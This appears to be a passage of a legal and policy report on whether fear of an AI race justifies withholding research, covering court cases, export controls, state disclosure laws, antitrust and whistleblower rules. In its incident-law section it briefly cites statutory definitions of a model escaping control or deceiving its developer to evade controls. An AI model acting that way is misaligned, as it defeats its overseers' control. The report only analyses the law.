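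Warren's written findings show how the stakes affected the standard of proof. He wrote in one finding that the article "could" help a country move faster, and in another that it "could materially reduce" the time required. A few paragraphs later, he found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". This is almost exactly Stewart's test, but Warren had no new evidence to justify changing "could" to "will". He also compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime. An enemy can attack a troopship within hours of such a report, whereas a country that read Morland's article would have needed years to build a bomb.

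### How the case collapsed

Other people soon found or worked out the same information. In May a researcher working for the magazine's supporters found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, then described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection printed the letter on 16 September.

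The government abandoned the case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) dates the dismissal to 1 October, and MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* notes that the magazine ran Morland's article in November. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so his decision does not bind other judges.

The weakness in Warren's argument from the disparity of risk is that he treated the injunction as though it would keep the secret. An injunction's benefit depends on the size of the harm and on how much the injunction reduces its likelihood. Warren considered that other countries might eventually develop the bomb anyway, and reasonably replied that even a delay could matter. But he did not seriously consider that another American might soon repeat Morland's work, which was a real possibility because Morland had succeeded without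 special training or access. The injunction kept the design out of print for less than six months.

The lawsuit may also have made Morland's article more useful to foreign governments. They would otherwise have had to wonder whether a freelance writer had got the physics right, but they learned from the case that Bethe and the Department of Energy thought he largely had.

Warren had a stronger argument about what the public needed to know. He saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details of a bomb to debate nuclear policy, and he restrained only the passages containing those details. An AI developer could make the same argument for withholding a training method, but less easily for withholding a figure for how fast its research is accelerating, because the public debate is partly about that figure.

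Later events give little support to the prediction of harm, although they can't refute it. India said it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, though many outside experts doubt this, and North Korea said it tested one in 2017. Nobody has publicly traced either programme's progress to The Progressive's article. A published AI method could plausibly help a rival much sooner, because a company that already has the chips may be able to try it within weeks.

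### How much open science helped the Soviet Union

The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was building better weapons with American research. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation asked the US National Academies to study whether tighter controls on scientific communication would help. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published its findings in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

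The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that a significant part of this was damaging, but it concluded that universities and open scientific communication were responsible for "very little" of the problem. Legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries mattered more. The panel was shown no documented case in which the United States had lost technology critical to its security as a direct result of open scientific communication.

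Universities had an interest in this conclusion, and the panel warned that the Soviet Union might still be trying despite the lack of documented cases. But the deputy director of the CIA and officials from the Defense Intelligence Agency briefed the panel, and they would have had good reason to mention a clear example if they had known of one.

The National Academies also explained that papers might help so little because the most valuable information was know-how, the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a working product. People mostly learned it by working alongside someone who already had it, and seldom from a written description. Soviet secrecy further limited what the Soviet Union could gain from American papers, because the researchers who could best understand them were often cut off from the people who designed weapons.

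This fits the history of GPT-3 fairly well, since Cottier estimated that OpenAI's published training settings saved EleutherAI about a month. But AI know-how is easier to write down than that of a 1980s chip factory. Code can contain the whole method, and anyone who obtains the code can run it. Researchers at an AI company are also usually in contact with the people who build its products.

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

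1. It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

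For research that met all four criteria but did not justify classification, the panel suggested limited agreements between the government and universities. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on a project. It could also ask to see a manuscript when the researcher submitted it to a publisher, and would then have 60 days to request changes, though the National Academies stressed that the government could not order changes. The panel also wanted the government to count how often it used such restrictions, which would have let outsiders check whether they were becoming routine.

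Many AI training methods would meet the first two criteria if "China" replaced "the Soviet Union". The third is harder to meet, because someone would have to estimate the months gained and show that they mattered militarily. The fourth would probably exclude most methods that Chinese developers have already published or built into their own models. For example, DeepSeek had described a reinforcement learning method of its own before OpenAI announced o1. An unpublished way of automating AI research might meet all four if no developer outside the United States had found it.

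The panel called the alternative "security by accomplishment," meaning staying ahead by doing better research, which open criticism and exchange make possible. It credited the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s with helping the United States dominate electronics. This argument applies better to countries than to companies. When one American company learns from another, the country may gain even though the company it learned from loses its lead, and anyone worried about a race among American developers would count that lost lead as a drawback.

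### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In September 1985 the Reagan administration issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually known as NSDD-189. It cited the Corson panel's finding and said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it, and each agency had to consider whether to do so before funding the research. The directive did not adopt the panel's middle category, though it allowed restrictions provided for by statute.

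When agencies consider classification before awarding funds, researchers can learn early whether they are likely to be free to publish. But agencies cannot always foresee which projects will produce something dangerous, so the directive also told them to review existing grants and contracts periodically. An agency could therefore still classify work after funding it, though classification drives away researchers who want to publish. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, but the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2003) describes renewed unease among policymakers after scientists published results that terrorists might use.

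NSDD-189 has little bearing on the companies that now lead AI research. It covers federally funded work, and it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, in contrast to proprietary research. That definition includes a federally funded university study of AI but not Anthropic's internal research, because the company pays for that research itself and keeps much of it secret. The directive therefore neither stops Anthropic from withholding its methods nor gives anyone a right to see them.

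### Whether encryption code is speech

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, because foreign governments could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. Officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and he sued in 1995.

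A federal trial judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed by two votes to one. It noted that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to each other. It objected mainly to the licensing procedure, under which officials could refuse a licence on very vague grounds, applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer, and no court could review the decision. The panel said it was not ruling that all software is expressive.

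The appeals ruling in *Bernstein v. United States*, which people often cite as having settled that code is speech, has no force as precedent. The full court withdrew it in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code publicly if they notified officials. Bernstein challenged the revised rules too, but a judge dismissed that case in 2003 after the government indicated that it would not enforce the disputed parts against him.

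Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a narrower ruling that still stands. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code without a licence, but would need one to export the programs electronically. The trial judge sided with the government because he thought source code mainly performs functions rather than expressing ideas. In April 2000 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed his decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

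The court added that the government may regulate code more easily than ordinary writing because code also makes a computer do something. The government would have to show that its rules served an important interest, such as national security, that the harm was real, that the rules would directly and materially reduce it, and that they did not burden much more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back for reconsideration under the relaxed rules without deciding whether any version was constitutional.

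The exception for printed code made the encryption rules easy to get around. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, took its source code out of the United States as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it. The rules may have slowed the spread of encryption by discouraging American companies from building it into ordinary products. But they did little to stop determined foreign readers, who are the readers the race argument is about.

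A paper explaining how to train an AI model has a stronger claim to protection as speech than Junger's programs, because it has no effect until someone acts on it. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have a weaker claim than the programs, because programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas but hardly anyone can read billions of weights that way. US appeals courts have not settled whether publishing weights is speech.

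### What export rules covered by December 2026

US export rules generally exempt technical information that is already public or that comes from fundamental research intended for publication. An American company can therefore post an unclassified AI paper that anyone in China can read without a licence. If it sent the same method privately to a Chinese company, it might need a licence, depending on the technology, the recipient and the intended use. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export.

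The government briefly had a specific rule for model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that a January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The government believed no existing model had reached that level. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most heavily trained published model. A single developer could therefore have freed many others from the rule by publishing a large enough model. The exemption for closed models follows the same logic as the Corson panel's fourth criterion, that there is little point in controlling what a rival can get elsewhere.

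The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule. As the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, the rule remained legally in effect for another year and a half. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, including its control on model weights.

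The replacement mainly covers computing power. For example, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China. A government that wants to slow Chinese AI can count chips and inspect data centres. This is hard, but it is easier than finding out who has read a paper, and it doesn't require suppressing anyone's speech.

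| Information or service | US export rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published AI paper | Generally exempt |
| Unpublished technical data | May need a licence, depending on the technology, recipient and use |
| Published model weights | Generally exempt |
| Unpublished model weights | No special worldwide control since 19 November, but general export rules can still apply |
| Use of a particular model | The government can intervene, as it did in June 2026 |

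On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking, but said it had not received detailed written support for that concern. The Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by 1 July but, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), had never explained them.

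The order restricted the use of a product and did not stop anyone from publishing research. The government's stated concern, as far as Anthropic could tell, was misuse and not a race. But the order shows that the government may have to produce much less evidence when it uses export powers than when it asks a court for an injunction. In 1979 officials had to defend their predictions to a judge before he would grant a lasting injunction, and the magazine could answer them with its own experts. In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut down two models before it had seen the government's case in any detail.

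A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 probably came closer than any other proposal to restricting AI publication to slow China. It would have banned Americans from exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China and from doing AI research with many Chinese institutions. Critics feared that it would cover openly published research and models, since people in China can download them. If courts had read it that way, the government would have had to defend a prior restraint on scientific papers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead encouraged American developers to release open models.

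Hawley's bill would also have banned imports of Chinese AI technology and intellectual property. DeepSeek has published training methods that American researchers use, so the ban, if read broadly, could have slowed American developers as well as Chinese ones.

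## Disclosure laws, trade secrets and agreements between competitors

Export rules limit what American developers may share abroad, but California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to publish information about the risks of their models. All three let developers withhold some of this information, but none lists fear of a race as a reason. A developer with that concern has to justify withholding on another ground that the law allows.

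### What developers have to publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires certain developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to post a report before they release a new frontier model (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts most of these requirements. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

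The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of these risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

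Neither state makes a developer publish its training methods or say how much AI is speeding up its research. These laws would therefore not have required Anthropic to publish most of the material it redacted, under a contract, from METR's assessment.

European Union rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer must publish a summary of its training data, and developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories give the AI Office a full report on each model, but publish a summary of it only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks.

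### Where fear of a race might fit

New York lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, "public safety, or the national security of the United States", or to comply with other laws. California allows the same redactions. The European code lets signatories remove material that would make their safety or security measures less effective, and cut their public summaries "to protect sensitive commercial information". The AI Act requires officials to protect "confidential business information or trade secrets" that developers send them.

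| | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Effectiveness of safety and security measures, sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain a redaction to the public? | Yes, as far as the reason for it allows | No |
| Must it keep the full version? | Yes, for five years | Yes, for ten years |
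| Does the regulator receive the full version? | Not automatically | Yes, unless national security law prevents it |

Trade secrecy is the easiest ground for redacting information. A training method usually has economic value because competitors do not know it, so the developer can redact it. The developer could do this even if publishing the method had no effect on the race, so a redaction on this ground is not evidence for or against the race argument.

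Public safety is a more natural ground for redacting information to avoid a race. Legislators probably had in mind details that would help someone make a weapon or defeat a safeguard, but neither state defines the term, and it is broad enough to include less direct dangers. Fear of a race with China might also qualify as a national security concern. On either ground, the redaction must be necessary, and a developer would struggle to show that it is if rivals already know the information.

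A developer in either state must also describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows. A developer that redacted information because it feared a race would have to tell readers so, but a single sentence might be enough. It would not have to estimate how many months the redaction would gain, or send anyone the full version. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general see the developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required, but the amended act dropped this provision.

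The European arrangement addresses the race argument better, because a regulator that builds no models can read everything while rivals see only a summary. But outside researchers also see only the summary, and may not know what it leaves out.

California and New York also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This matters for cases like Anthropic's August report, whose public version sounded more certain than the private one. The report probably did not break California's rule, because the reworded sentence was about the pace of research and agreed with Anthropic's central estimate. But unlike a marked redaction, the rewording did not show readers that something was missing.

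### Incidents that the public may never hear about

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours for most incidents and 24 hours for imminent danger. The European code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

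These reports go to officials, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. From 2028, New York's office will publish information about incidents once a year, but only in anonymised, combined form.

Many serious incidents may not qualify. Under both state laws, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, qualifies. The laws therefore guarantee the public very little information about incidents, even though the argument for withholding information to avoid a race is weakest for this kind.

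### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A second California law, AB 2013, has no exemption for trade secrets. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether the developer bought it. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law.

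xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing its models. It said developers spend heavily to find good data, particularly from sources their competitors do not use, and that customers care much more about how a model performs than about its data. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also used the word "roadmap" to defend his company's redactions. He argued that faster rivals would be dangerous, while xAI was worried about its business, but both first had to show that rivals would learn something useful.

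On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-data transparency law. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had not claimed that its datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. Its complaint conceded that many AI companies use some of the same data. Bernal accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but he wanted xAI to show that its own were (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

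OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without going to court, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* considers this a problem for xAI. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes OpenAI's summary as general. The summary names broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. A rival could do very little with this information. xAI also published a short summary the day after it sued, and said that it revealed no secrets.

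The dispute is over how much more detail California could demand. A company whose advantage came from one unusual source would lose more by naming it than OpenAI lost by listing partnerships. If xAI had such a source, it could have asked to describe the source to the judge under seal.

### Trade secrets as property

xAI's trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the government test data on its pesticides. The Court found that publishing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality. There was no taking if Monsanto had known, when it submitted the data, that the government might disclose it.

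Tobacco companies later won a similar case. Massachusetts had required them to report each cigarette brand's ingredients in order of weight, and the state could publish the lists if this might benefit public health. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down the requirement. The lists would have revealed much of what the companies had spent heavily to keep secret, and the judges doubted that publication would do much for smokers' health.

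California's summaries reveal much less than a recipe would. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a developer that has found a better rule for filtering data and can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule. He also doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected the law to keep the information in such summaries secret, because AI was a new industry that was likely to be regulated. This argument is less convincing for models released before AB 2013 existed, since the law covers releases back to 2022 and developers cannot undo them.

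Hattingh thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from a trade-secret challenge because they deal with disasters and let developers redact their secrets. A broad ruling on free speech could still threaten them.

### How far California can compel companies to speak

The earlier beer and pharmacy cases were about governments suppressing facts, but compelling a company to state facts, as AB 2013 does, can also violate the First Amendment. Bernal decided that the required summaries were probably commercial speech and applied the Central Hudson test. He thought it "strains credulity" that no customer could use them (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). A customer might want to know, for instance, whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

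But he also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. At this stage xAI had to show that it would probably succeed, whereas at trial California would have to prove that the law passes the test. The thin evidence that favoured California in March could therefore favour xAI at trial.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and wants strict scrutiny, the test that laws rarely survive. In its final written argument it said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that xAI had not identified a single secret it would have to publish. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices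 and climate change. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Meanwhile the law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling that applies strict scrutiny could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Even a narrower ruling might leave them open to challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to give opinions on contentious subjects. A risk assessment contains more judgement than a list of data sources, so a developer could argue that SB 53 also compels it to state opinions.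 California could reply that SB 53 requires developers to report the results of assessments they have already made.

### How a court removed the need to prove harm

The evidence a company needs to keep information secret can change even when the danger stays the same. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. It exempts commercial and financial information that is "confidential", a word Congress did not define.

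In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the financial records of companies that ran businesses in national parks. The federal appeals court in Washington held that such records were confidential only if releasing them would probably make it harder for the government to obtain information in future or cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the company. For the next 45 years, an agency or company that argued that release would cause competitive harm usually had to offer evidence about the market.

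That requirement decided the early rulings in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps, a federal benefit for buying groceries. After a two-day trial, the judge accepted that the grocery business was very competitive and that the figures might be of some use to rivals. But she did not think the harm was likely to be substantial, so she ordered the department to release the figures.

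In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the statute does not mention competitive harm. He held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The figures stayed secret, although nobody had produced new evidence that releasing them would harm any grocer. Justice Stephen Breyer would have required some genuine harm, and he objected that information about dealings between government and business should not be unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so".

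Agencies must again show some harm, though it need not be substantial. A 2016 amendment lets them withhold a document only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would damage an interest the exemption protects. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York decided that this exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests.

Suppose Anthropic gave METR's full report to a federal agency that promised to keep it confidential, and a journalist requested it. Under the 1974 test, the journalist could point out that OpenAI had published its own training scores and ask what substantial harm Anthropic would suffer if similar scores became public. Under the 2019 test, the agency could probably justify withholding the report by showing little more than that Anthropic keeps its scores private and was promised confidentiality.

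The best argument for the weaker requirement is that companies may tell the government more if they trust it to keep the information confidential. The appeals court in Washington had already accepted this argument for volunteered information in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). A nuclear industry body had given the regulator reports on safety incidents on condition that it did not release them. The court let the regulator withhold them without proof of competitive harm, because the industry did not customarily publish such reports. AI developers that volunteer accounts of near misses could make the same argument. The argument is weak for reports that SB 53 requires, since developers have to submit those anyway.

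### Why competitors can't simply agree to keep quiet

A developer that withholds its results on its own does not usually break antitrust law, but an agreement with its rivals to withhold them may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The obvious defence is that competition in AI is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a very similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

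The society's ethical code forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to offer unrealistically low prices and then do careless work, endangering the public. No justice voted to uphold the ban. Justice Stevens called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He wrote that courts may ask only how an agreement affects competition, because Congress had already decided that competition is good.

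The Court left open the possibility that bidding sometimes makes buildings less safe. It assumed that competition might sometimes have bad effects and told industries to take that argument to Congress, which can exempt them from antitrust law.

In a similar case in 1986, a group of Indiana dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who used them to decide whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for proper care. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that competitors can't agree to withhold information from customers because they think the customers would make bad decisions with it.

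Companies have also used such agreements to avoid making their products safer. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls and not to compete in publicising them. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI agreement that stopped the most careful developer from talking about its precautions could have the same effect.

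### When a restriction might help competition

In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court was more lenient toward competitors who restrict information. About three-quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association, whose code prohibited misleading advertising. In practice, the association used the code to block most advertisements that promised low fees or general discounts, as well as claims about the quality of care. The Federal Trade Commission condemned these restrictions after only a brief analysis of the market.

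The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that this was too hasty. Patients find it hard to judge dental care, so limits on vague promises might help them compare dentists, or might have no effect on competition. The justices sent the case back for closer review, and the appeals court then found that the commission had not proved any harm.

The engineers had argued that clients should not compare prices because competition was dangerous. The dentists argued that their rules would make comparison more reliable. Only the second argument is open to AI developers in court, and it supports some proposals better than others:

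- **Publishing results in a common format.** Developers could say that shared tests would let customers compare models, much as California's dentists defended rules against vague discounts. *California Dental* would give them a hearing, although the government could still prove that the arrangement reduced competition.
- **Keeping results secret to avoid a race.** This is very close to what the engineers and the Indiana dentists did. Developers could argue instead that a score such as log-perplexity misleads customers, but then they would have to explain why publishing the score with an explanation would not be enough.
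- **Limiting the pace of development.** A joint limit on training, such as the one Pachocki proposed, would delay better products, and the main reason for it, that rivalry makes developers careless, is the one the Court refused to consider in 1978.

Developers could more easily defend a narrow pact, such as one to share only ways to detect attacks. They could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. And they can lawfully campaign together for legislation that limits the pace of development or exempts them, as the Court recommended to the engineers.

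The law may therefore forbid an agreement that would make everyone safer. But the companies would also profit from less competition, which is a good reason for someone who does not share in those profits to decide whether to allow the agreement.

### What employees may reveal

Companies also rely on their staff to keep secrets. Trade-secret law protects information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it private, so developers have a legal reason to make employees sign confidentiality agreements. California does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, but departing employees may not take trade secrets with them. xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025, according to PPC Land.

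Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. After journalists reported on the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former employees from the promise. A ban on criticism is hard to justify by fear of a race, because it also covers opinions that contain nothing a rival could use.

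SB 53 bars developers from using such contracts to stop employees who handle critical safety risks from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not punish employees for giving these warnings, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for them. The protection covers fairly few people, so a researcher who works on training and notices a problem by chance may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct.

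New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law protects employees who report serious dangers to public safety. Federal law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

An employee who believed that a redaction hid a catastrophic danger could take the full document to California's attorney general, and rivals would learn nothing from this unless the document leaked. SB 53 does not protect disclosure to the press, so if the attorney general did not act and the employee then went to a newspaper, the company could sue for breach of contract.

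## A test for claims that disclosure would fuel a race

There is no agreed test for when fear of a race justifies withholding information about AI. A test could combine the claims that make up the race argument with the evidence that US courts demanded in cases such as Coors, but no court or regulator has adopted this test, and no developer has tried to pass it.

### What the withholding party should show

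The party that wants to withhold information has usually seen it, and its critics usually have not, so that party should have to justify withholding it. It should show seven things. All the examples in the table are invented.

| What to show | Adequate evidence | Inadequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which information, and which rival would use it | "These two pages describe how we filter training data. Company B has the chips to use the method and, as far as we know, filters differently." | "Competitors could benefit from parts of this document." |
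| By what channel the rival would gain | Company B published a failed attempt at the same method, and the two pages explain why it failed. | "Anything about a leading developer is valuable." |
| Roughly how many months withholding gains | A range of two to five months, with the reasoning behind it | "It would save them a lot of time." |
| Why those months reduce harm | A dated plan for safety work that takes longer than the present lead allows | "A responsible company should stay in front." |
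| That the secret will hold, and that other conduct is consistent | Forty people know the method, none has left, and the company has not promoted the results. | The company withholds the method but advertises what it achieved. |
| That no narrower step would do | An outside specialist could reconstruct the method from every shorter version. | The company withholds a hundred pages because ten are sensitive. |
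| That the gain exceeds the public's loss | A written comparison by someone who has read the material and owns no shares | A list of the dangers of publishing |

A developer can estimate how long a rival would need to copy a method from its written description by giving that description to an internal team that has never worked on the method and timing them. Estimating how long the rival would need without the description is harder, but specialists who have not seen it can make predictions, and the developer can later compare these with what rivals did.

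The developer doesn't need to be certain about any of the seven. If it doubts that the secret will hold, it should count fewer months, so that the final comparison reflects the doubt. The developer fails the test if it offers nothing on one of them, as Florida's accountancy board did when it could not describe a single incident.

A company can avoid the test by saying that it is withholding the information to protect its business, since nobody expects it to justify commercial secrecy this way. But then it can't also claim to be withholding the information for everyone's safety.

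### How heavy the burden should be

Withholding detailed training methods should require the least evidence, because a rival can use them directly and the public learns little about danger from them. Withholding risk findings and incident reports should require the most evidence, because they help outsiders most and rivals least.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line. It proposes that developers give details of their training runs, such as computing power, data and techniques, only to governments. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive risk assessments, accounts of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards, but a developer would receive this information only if it contributed some of its own. The paper would keep training details from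 other developers because they are commercially sensitive, but someone worried about a race would draw the line in much the same place.

They acknowledge that the two categories overlap but offer no exact rule for techniques that belong in both. A developer could therefore lighten its burden by labeling a finding of risk as a method. One solution is to apply the heavier burden to any passage that outsiders need in order to judge a danger, whatever else the passage contains.

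Progress figures fall between the two, and OpenAI has argued for treating them more like findings of risk. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), it said that transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to know how the best systems are developing inside the companies. In November OpenAI repeated that AI developers should have to report publicly how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors. Its argument is more persuasive when a safety commitment depends on the figure, as Anthropic's did.

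A government should need much stronger evidence to ban publication than a company should need to withhold its own findings. When a company keeps quiet, everyone else is still free to publish the same discovery, but a ban also silences people who made the discovery independently, as Howard Morland did when he worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb. If the government is wrong, nobody can legally correct the mistake by publishing. The government should therefore have to prove its case to a judge, with the other side present, and the ban should have an end date. A contract that silences an evaluator or employee should require more evidence than a company's own silence but less than a government ban, because the person it binds may think the public ought to know.

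### Marginal risk and the demand for evidence

Asking for evidence before anyone restricts information is controversial in AI policy. Much of the argument has been about open-weight models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging them by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. Someone who warns of a danger would have to:

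1. identify the threat
2. estimate how serious it is without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. give evidence that open models make it worse
5. consider how easily people could defend against the additional danger
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and concluded that the research was not yet good enough to show how much risk open models added. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, similarly thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

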